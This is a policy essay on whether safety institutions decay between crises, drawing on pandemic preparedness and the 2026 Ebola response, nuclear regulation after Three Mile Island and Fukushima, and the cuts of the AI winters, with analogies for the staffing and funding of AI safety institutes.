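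The White House left its pandemic preparedness office unstaffed while bird flu was spreading, Goodman reported in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*. A White House spokesperson later told NOTUS that the government was learning from the "damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates." The administration remembered the last pandemic well but drew different lessons from it, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the neglect.

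In early July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Africa, the administration brought in Sara Brenner from the health department to lead the office. NOTUS describes Brenner as the office's only official. A second specialist, Rachel Idowu, returned to the National Security Council. The White House says this council and two others handle pandemic preparedness with the federal agencies. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Brenner as director but lists the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant.

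The staff shortage seems to have slowed even the administration's own plans. In 2025 President Trump ordered new guidelines for research that could make viruses more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. A year later officials had still not released them, and a former official blamed high turnover among the people responsible.

The 2022 law kept the office in existence, so the White House could revive it without going back to Congress. But the law did not require the president to staff it, and it could not bring back the people who had left. A government could empty an AI safety institute of its staff in the same way, without changing the law that created it.

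### Two assessments of the world's defenses

Sharma and colleagues wrote the opening chapter of the 2025 volume on pandemics in *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on which health measures deserve funding. They conclude that the cycle persists and that its causes have grown stronger. Before COVID-19, the main obstacle to preparedness was indifference. Since then, many people have come to oppose public health measures, and even basic preparations have become harder.

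Neglect can set in because fear fades, as the usual account of the cycle holds, but also because harsh or unpopular measures during a panic leave people hostile to the institutions that imposed them. A larger shock may then produce more resistance as well as more reform. A severe AI accident could have the same effect if governments responded with rules that much of the public resented.

The danger has not shrunk enough to justify lower spending. The volume's modelers estimate a roughly 20 percent chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years, or about 2.2 percent a year if the risk is constant. They expect an average of about 2.5 million deaths a year. They also expect pandemic influenza to do about twice as much harm as new coronaviruses, so a government that prepared only for another COVID-19 would miss the larger threat. Models of such rare events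 are uncertain, and the volume's ranking of what governments should do relies heavily on expert opinion.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to monitor the world's readiness for health crises, reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. GPMB's report *A World on the Edge* (2026) compares the effects of six international health emergencies over the past decade. The accompanying press release, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), states that "the world is not safer from pandemics."

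One of the board's measures is how long vaccines took to reach poor countries, which was 17 months for COVID-19 and almost two years from the start of the outbreak for mpox. The board also found that development aid had fallen to levels last seen in 2009. It tracks 90 indicators, but this report concentrates on the harm that emergencies did, which depends on the disease as well as on preparedness. The board accepts that new programs have improved some defenses, but argues that political division, environmental damage and more travel have offset the gains.

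The board's mandate ends in 2026. It has asked governments to replace it with a permanent, independent monitor, but they could instead let regular monitoring lapse.

### New rules and an unfinished treaty

International rules have fared better than funding. In 2024 the WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected them in July 2025, and they took effect that September for the countries that had not rejected them.

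On May 20, 2025, member states also adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. It does not yet bind anyone, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and those that did so would get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Developing countries have disagreed with the United States and some rich European countries over the terms.

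Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that at a September meeting they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, including whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own WHO sharing arrangement. In November they reaffirmed their commitment to a later deadline of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

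Some delegates told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. But in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects warned that delay could endanger the process. People who want to build institutions in quiet periods would side with the delegates, since careful drafting takes time. Yet the main obstacle is a conflict over who gets what, which more time may not settle.

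The United Nations held a high-level meeting on pandemics on September 25, 2026, where it hoped to adopt a declaration by consensus. The United States objected to what it called "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its mention of the unfinished annex. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the EU also had reservations about the declaration's position on patents, and that Italy supported neither the Pandemic Agreement nor the amended regulations.

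The General Assembly adopted the declaration on October 12 by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Argentina and Israel opposed, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026). The vote shows that most governments still support preparedness in principle, but the declaration does not bind them to do or pay anything.

### The Ebola emergency of 2026

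A new outbreak soon tested these arrangements. In May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Bundibugyo virus caused the outbreak, but the licensed Ebola vaccines had been developed against a different species.

By early June the Pandemic Fund's board had released up to $220.6 million under its emergency procedures, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). The World Bank's earlier pandemic insurance had been much slower to pay out for COVID-19, so the new fund was an improvement. But this was grant money that could otherwise have paid for preparedness, and the fund will have less for that purpose unless donors replace it.

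Most other donors were slower. On June 5 the WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, asked for $518 million to fight the outbreak for six months. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, admitted they were "still playing catch-up", according to The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Two weeks later, The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026) reported that donors had delivered less than 10 percent of what they had pledged for Congo and Uganda. In mid-July the WHO still had less than half the money it needed, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026).

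Congo had 515 confirmed cases on June 6, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and WHO counted 5,794 by August 26. Pledges then rose sharply, and total commitments reached about $2.9 billion at a meeting the United States convened in New York on September 23, according to Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026). Donors had promised about as much for one outbreak in four months as the Pandemic Fund had attracted in more than three years. The comparison is rough because the Ebola total includes aid in kind and a contribution from the Pandemic Fund.

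A month later, donors had paid only 35 percent of the roughly $3 billion they had pledged, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026). That was about $1 billion, or twice what the WHO and Africa CDC had requested in June, but confirmed cases had risen about 18-fold since then, to 9,735. By December 2, the WHO had counted 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths in Congo.

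Late funding was only one reason the outbreak grew. Fighting and fear drove people from their homes in the affected areas, and health workers were following up about 80 percent of patients' contacts each week, below the 95 percent target. Uganda has long experience with Ebola and had far fewer cases. It had no new ones from July 16 until at least late August, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its government for controlling the virus quickly. Trained teams can still stop an outbreak while it is small, but that is also when donors find it easiest to delay funding them.

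Funding rose again, but only after the outbreak had become a disaster. The United States accounted for $886 million of the September total, nearly a third, while its White House pandemic office had a staff of one.

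## Whether safety attention after nuclear accidents wears off

Nuclear power is a harder test of whether legal powers can keep attention on safety than pandemic preparedness is, because regulators can order a dangerous reactor to shut down. Accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 each led to new rules and organizations, and the years between accidents gave regulators and companies plenty of time to become less careful.

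### What the three accidents built

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of one of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency water. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. A valve had stuck in the same way 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, but operators there noticed in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen again, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, point out that the industry can learn a great deal from such lesser incidents, although they get much less scrutiny than accidents.

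A commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, mostly blamed people and organizations. It wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners who ran the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power. According to Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, the Kemeny Commission also wanted the company running a plant to stay responsible for managing an accident "in all circumstances". The NRC introduced new requirements for control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and inspected plants more closely. In December 1979 the companies that ran the plants founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

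In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, on reporting accidents and helping each other deal with them. More demanding arrangements took longer. Operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to review one another's plants, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996. The convention's members must keep their regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years they review each other's safety reports, such as *The United States of America Ninth National Report* (2022), which the NRC and INPO prepared. The convention has no penalties for countries that do badly.

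On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later, EU leaders called for "stress tests" of whether Europe's plants could withstand extreme earthquakes and floods or a complete loss of power and cooling. The European Commission reported in 2012 that 24 reactors had no backup control room, and estimated that all the needed improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. A 2014 EU law established regular joint reviews, covering a new safety topic at least every six years. Japan replaced its regulator with a more independent one, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012.

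### How INPO works

About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own employees and staff on loan from rival companies to each American plant for roughly two weeks. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, then discuss the problems they find with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly meeting, it has shown the industry's chief executives how each other's plants scored. It does not publish the grades, which may make staff more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking its work.

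The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has also considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, and has required its members to belong to INPO.

These pressures sometimes worked slowly. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little until the NRC closed the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter about its management, and the company's president and chairman stepped down in 1988. Pressure from other companies was much more effective once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

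Companies kept paying for INPO when no accident was in the news. The writer Devanney attributes this to the Price-Anderson Act, which requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. But in 1979 the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor, so the law was probably not the main reason for founding INPO. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, which gave owners a stronger reason to stay members.

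Owners also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. Better maintenance was profitable too. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 but have produced about 90 percent since 2000. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place says the chief executives on its board expect it to be demanding. INPO inspects these executives' own plants, so it depends on them continuing to want criticism.

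Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for oil companies, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry's main lobby group set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but oil companies had no mutual insurer that could make membership a condition of cover.

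WANO also had less power than INPO because it had no single regulator or insurer behind it. Before 2011 its reviews focused on how companies ran their plants and paid little attention to whether the designs could survive an extreme flood. Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was a member. After the accident, WANO widened its reviews and agreed to carry them out at least every four years.

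### Fewer sudden shutdowns after Three Mile Island

Unplanned outages, in which a fault forces a plant to stop, fell sharply after the American reforms. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) uses these outages as a sign of danger because most begin with a "scram", a sudden shutdown in which control rods enter the core to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts great strain on equipment, and every scram relies on safety systems that might fail.

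Simple counts of outages can mislead, since a plant that is already closed for repairs cannot have one. The researchers therefore followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. They modeled the risk that a running plant would have an unplanned outage as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx),

where t is the time since the plant started up and h₀(t) is the way risk changes with that time at every plant. The term a captures how risky a particular plant was in each of three periods, and bx adjusts for factors such as the time since it last refueled.

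| Period | Average risk of an unplanned outage, relative to 1976–79 | 95% confidence interval | Average days of operation before any outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 1.00 | | 26.1 |
| 1980–85 | 0.80 | 0.73–0.87 | 32.9 |
| 1986–91 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.56 | 53.3 |

Between the first and last periods, the risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any. Twelve of the 15 plants that had been riskiest before the accident improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 safest. If random variation had made the riskiest plants look better later, it should also have made the safest ones look worse, but they hardly changed.

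Most of the improvement came more than six years after the accident, long after the panic was over. Plants usually improve more slowly as they age, but these improved faster in their second decade. David and colleagues think the delay fits the slow pace of the reforms. The number of full-scale control room simulators, for example, rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million.

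The study could not separate the effects of INPO from those of the NRC, because both covered every American plant. Chernobyl may also have contributed, since it happened four months into the last period. A plant with few outages is not necessarily safe. Before the accident, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, although its cooling system had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted.

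*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as having made American nuclear regulation permanently stricter. The severe corrosion found in the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002 gave reason to doubt that.

### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through the six-inch steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held the water in. It was not designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, called the incident the most serious safety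 issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

The corrosion had been visible since at least 1998, according to an NRC inspection team quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC's inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors, but GAO found that they did not understand what these signs meant and did not fully report them. The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, though more scrutiny might have shown that this view was wrong.

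The NRC's inspector general investigated why the agency had let the plant keep running. In August 2001 the NRC had asked plants at high risk of cracked tubes to inspect them by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but agreed to let it run until February 16. The inspector general concluded that the NRC allowed the delay in large part to save FirstEnergy money, and that it seemed to want "absolute proof of a safety problem" before closing a plant.

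The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), called the report "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" on most points. He said that the agency's experts had unanimously judged the delay safe, that the cracks fell within the range they had predicted, and that they had not known about the corrosion. The commissioners accepted only part of one of the five findings, agreeing that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and better understood the company's temporary safety measures.

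GAO later supported much of the criticism, finding that the NRC's risk estimate was too low and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. But the NRC's failure to notice the corrosion was worse than the delay, because it went on for years and the delay lasted less than seven weeks.

The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years, and later said it had given its inspectors more training and changed how it assessed companies' safety culture. But by 2004 it had not carried out more than half of its planned changes, and it rejected GAO's advice to write guidance on when to close a plant. The episode shows that attention can wear off even in an agency with strong legal powers, but that a near miss can revive it.

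The American response to Fukushima weakened in a different way. In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to have portable pumps and generators in case they lost power. Companies also recalculated the earthquakes and floods their plants might face, and some found larger dangers than the plants were designed for. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against a general rule requiring companies to protect the emergency equipment from those larger dangers. The majority preferred to deal with plants individually.

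### Japan's regulators before and after Fukushima

The International House of Japan (2026) lists five inquiries into Fukushima. Japan's parliament appointed one of them, the first independent commission of its kind in the country's history. That commission's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan), concluded that the disaster was "manmade" and that the companies had captured their regulators.

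The main regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The inquiry found that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but the regulator did not make the company prepare for one. When the regulator told companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake standards, TEPCO put off its final report until 2016. In the early 1990s, a second government body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure and asked the companies to write the reasons why they need not.

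The regulator had also learned of measures that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep reactors cool if a plant suffered major damage, but it did not pass them on. The inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

Japan's case is weaker evidence of decay than Davis-Besse, because Japan's regulator had never been independent. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Japan had joined in the 1990s, already required an effective separation between regulation and promotion. The treaty stayed in force, but Japan did not change its institutions until after the Fukushima disaster.

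The new regulator has been tougher. It applies new standards to old reactors, and in November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because an active fault might lie under the Tsuruga plant. But it has also faced pressure to loosen the rules. After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible 20-year extension. The government later wanted to exclude years spent offline from that limit, and in February 2023 the regulator approved the necessary changes by four votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified them.

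### Staff, research and fees at the NRC

The NRC's size has followed the nuclear industry's growth and decline more closely than it has followed accidents. Its staff fell from more than 3,000 in the early 1990s to about 2,800 around 2000, then grew to almost 4,000 by 2010 as companies applied to build new reactors. Most of those projects never went ahead, partly because natural gas became cheap. The table shows the NRC's requests since then, from its *Congressional Budget Justification* for 2012 to the NRC's (2026) request for 2027.

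| Fiscal year | Full-time posts requested | Budget requested (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,981 | 1,038 |
| 2014 | 3,919 | 1,055 |
| 2021 | 2,868 | 863 |
| 2026 | 2,792 | 971 |
| 2027 | 2,606 | 892 |

Over these 15 years, the number of posts fell by 35 percent and the budget fell by roughly 40 percent after inflation, while the number of operating reactors fell by only about a tenth. Hiring did not surge after Fukushima. In its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2013), the NRC asked for 57 fewer posts than Congress had funded for 2012. Some of the later cuts were reasonable, since the NRC had hired people to review reactors that were never built.

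Safety research had shrunk earlier. The NRC spent roughly $200 million a year on it in the early 1980s, when the accident had made core meltdowns an urgent subject, but well under $100 million a year by the late 1990s. Part of the work was finished, but the agency also had less money to look for dangers nobody had yet identified.

Since 1991, fees from nuclear companies and other license holders have paid for most of the NRC's budget. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) puts fees at $819 million of the $971 million requested for 2026, or 84 percent. Congress would therefore save taxpayers little by cutting the agency's budget. USAFacts calculates that the NRC's net federal spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from $1.51 billion in 1980 to $169 million in 2025, but most of that drop is due to the fees.

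The NRC collects fees but still depends on Congress, which must let it spend the money each year. During one lapse in appropriations, the agency said it had stopped normal operations except for essential safety work and some other tasks, including work President Trump had ordered to speed up licensing.

Fees also give companies a reason to want a smaller regulator. POWER Magazine describes a hearing at which one congressman cited the fees when urging the NRC to be more efficient, and another suggested it could shrink through retirements and resignations. The chairman, Stephen Burns, replied that people do not always leave the jobs an agency can spare. When plants close, the remaining ones may have to pay more unless the NRC cuts its costs. NEI, the industry's main lobby group, reported in *NRC Open to Dialogue on Fee Collection* that the NRC's staff had already dropped from 3,800 to 3,250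 and that more plant closures were likely. In 2019 Congress capped the yearly fees for operating reactors. The following year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), the NRC expected to lose 109 posts, partly because three plants had closed. A levy on AI companies could expose an AI safety body to similar pressure in a slump.

### The reform of the NRC since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024 to speed up licensing new reactors. The act gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reported in September 2026 that the agency lost about 500 more employees than it gained over the next two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. By July 2026 the NRC had used the new powers only to pay 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses. It had told Congress in 2025 that it had made 27 direct hires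 since the previous October, presumably under older powers.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger reform in Executive Order 14300. He told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and cut the work of its independent safety advisers to the legal minimum. He also called for staff cuts, although the licensing offices could grow.

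Supporters argue that the NRC had focused too much on the dangers of reactors and too little on the harm of not building them, such as air pollution from coal plants. The reactor company NuScale spent about $500 million preparing its first design for approval. In June 2026, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that regulators must work faster because demand for electricity is soaring (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). AI data centers account for part of that demand. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor closed in 2019, and its owner plans to restart it to supply Microsoft.

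Some of the changes seem modest. The first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the order lets companies use results from government test reactors, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reported in October. Companies must still meet the agency's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and their own that could affect safety. In November the NRC limited its safety advisory committee to reviewing new designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, but advisers who review fewer subjects are less likely to notice a danger that the agency has wrongly classed as minor.

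Other proposals go further. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. The NRC also wants to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit, and to manage doses by fixed thresholds instead.

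Two senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, questioned the scale of the reform in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied the combined effect of so many changes. They also asked which inspections it had postponed to make time for the revisions, and what evidence of declining safety would lead it to restore a rule.

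The NRC has become less independent of the president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. The agency must now send important rules to the White House for review. It still has its legal powers, but its commissioners have more reason to fear using them against the president's wishes.

The reform has sped up some decisions. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor planned by the company TerraPower in Wyoming a month ahead of an already shortened schedule. But most of the new reactors have not been built yet, so it is too early to tell from accident and outage records whether the reform has made them less safe. The pressure on the NRC also came from politicians who are paying close attention to nuclear power because they want more of it, rather than from fading attention. A regulator can lose staff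 and independence for either reason.

### Everyday faults and rare disasters

The parts of the system that help reactors run reliably have lasted best. Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. WANO still reviews plants around the world, and simulator training has become routine. Owners benefit from this work every year, whether or not anyone remembers Three Mile Island.

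Protection against rare disasters has been easier to neglect, because it costs money and usually brings in none. The NRC relaxed its scrutiny of a plant with a good record, cut its safety research and declined to require stronger protection against extreme floods. Japan's former regulator let TEPCO postpone preparations for a tsunami. Laws kept the NRC in existence throughout, but they did not guarantee that it would have enough experts or that those experts would be free to act.

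Even INPO may depend on its members having something to lose. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several startups planning new kinds of reactors have been reluctant to join, though TerraPower has done so (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). A startup without a working reactor has no income to lose if an accident happens elsewhere. AI companies do have products to protect, and in a slowdown they would probably keep fixing the faults that annoy their customers, but they would have less commercial reason to keep testing for dangers that no customer had yet encountered.

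## What the AI winters cut and what survived

The AI winters followed disappointment with AI itself, as an AI slowdown might. But governments and companies cut money for building AI, because no government AI safety body existed yet.

Some researchers worried about where their work might lead. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes a 1972 conference at Lake Como, Italy, where ten of them, including John McCarthy and Donald Michie, took contradictory positions on the social implications of machine intelligence. Built In's *What Is AI Winter?* suggests that AI winters give regulators "a chance to catch up". In the 1970s and 1980s several governments passed privacy laws for computer databases, but none set up a regulator for AI, presumably because there was little AI to regulate.

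### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, predicted that computers might translate texts in important fields within five years, or perhaps three. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade.

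By 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted outside advice on machine translation, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman, Pierce (1965), wrote that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its translations to make them useful, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more to produce than ordinary ones.

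ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) also questioned whether the government was short of translators. The federal employment service in Washington had about 500 translators registered as looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

The committee wanted some research on computers and language to continue. The academy feared that funders would read the report in isolation and also cut computational linguistics, the use of computers to study how language works. Pierce therefore recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on it at four or five centers, and the academy printed this advice at the front of the report.

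Readers remembered the ALPAC report's verdict on machine translation better than its recommendations. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) judges that the report ended substantial American funding for the field for about twenty years and made interest in it "almost shameful". A year after the report appeared, Nelson (1967) found projects at only a few American institutions, including Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA.

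### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for university research, was receiving more and more funding applications for work on AI. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent survey. Lighthill based the survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), on two months of reading and discussion. The historian Jon Agar found, in Lighthill's papers, a cost estimate of £491.40 for 39 days' work.

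Lighthill saw respectable achievements in automation and in computer models of the brain, though far fewer than researchers had expected. He saw much less progress in the robots and general problem-solving programs that were supposed to connect these two areas, so he doubted that AI was a single field.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks d moves ahead without shortcuts must examine about 35^d positions. A computer 100 times as fast can look only about 1.3 moves further (ln 100 / ln 35). He concluded that programs worked only when people built into them a great deal of knowledge about a narrow problem.

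Lighthill also compared the field's results with its promises. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Fifteen years later, Lighthill found that the best programs played like county club players in England and that chess masters beat them easily. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997. In 1960 Simon had expected machines to be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, but no such machines existed by 1985. In 1972 some respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

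The council published the survey with responses from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The scientists who responded included Michie, who ran Britain's leading AI laboratory at Edinburgh and objected strongly. British AI then declined for almost a decade, though research continued at Edinburgh and a few other universities.

*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) explains why the survey had so much effect. Lam, a former civil servant, had sat on a board that made decisions about research and, during the same period, on a jury. In both, people who were unsure what to think were grateful when somebody expressed a strong view. The survey's reputation as hostile to AI was enough to tip such committees against the field, and it most influenced the many people who had not read it. Lam still thought Lighthill had been right more often than wrong.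 But Lighthill had written that computer recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and neural networks were reading handwritten checks in the 1990s.

### American cuts in the 1970s

Most American money for AI came from ARPA (later DARPA), the Defense Department's research agency. In the 1960s, Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

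Senator Mike Mansfield wanted to limit military influence over science, and his 1969 amendment barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct link to a military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the department's research agency, ARPA, kept asking researchers for military uses and definite results. AI funding suffered because political priorities changed, regardless of whether AI worked. Pandemic funding suffered in the same way when the money went to other emergencies.

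DARPA also ended its speech understanding program, which had run from 1971 to 1976 at about $3 million a year. It had asked for a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, handled 1,011 words with few errors, but it was slow and accepted only a limited range of sentence structures. Although researchers could reasonably say they had met the target, DARPA could also reasonably say it had no usable system, and it did not fund a second phase.

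### The dispute over a first AI winter

Many accounts treat these events as the first AI winter, usually dated from 1974 to 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it never happened. Membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rose from 1,241 in 1973, the year the council published Lighthill's survey, to 3,500 by mid-1978. The group grew by about 23 percent a year in that period, compared with about 19 percent a year over the previous four years. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The term "artificial intelligence" also appeared in books more and more often through the 1970s.

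Club membership is a poor measure of research funding, since it costs little and attracts people who only want to follow the news. Haigh accepts that the few large laboratories funded by DARPA may have suffered, and suggests that the field's memory comes mostly from them because their researchers gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Both accounts can therefore be true, with interest in AI growing while money became harder to get at laboratories that had depended on a single generous sponsor.

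The role of Lighthill's survey is also in dispute. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archives to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the survey as independent. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further and describes the survey as a way to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) agrees that the steer was strong but leaves open how much it affected the conclusions. If the council had already wanted to spend less, disappointing results gave it a reason to act but were not the only cause of the cuts.

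The dispute leaves only one AI winter that historians widely accept. It also shows why a future slowdown could hurt AI safety institutes even if public interest in AI kept growing. An institute is highly visible and depends on one government budget, so it resembles the laboratories at MIT and Edinburgh more than the thousands of people who joined SIGART.

### The boom of the 1980s

AI came back with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The best known was XCON, which selected the parts needed for each computer ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

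Governments joined in because of a scare about Japan. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who cofounded three companies, warned that without huge public investment Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions. Several governments responded with their own programs.

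| Program | Years | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | ¥54 billion, or about $400 million |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–88 | £350 million, including £150 million from industry |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–93 | $1 billion |
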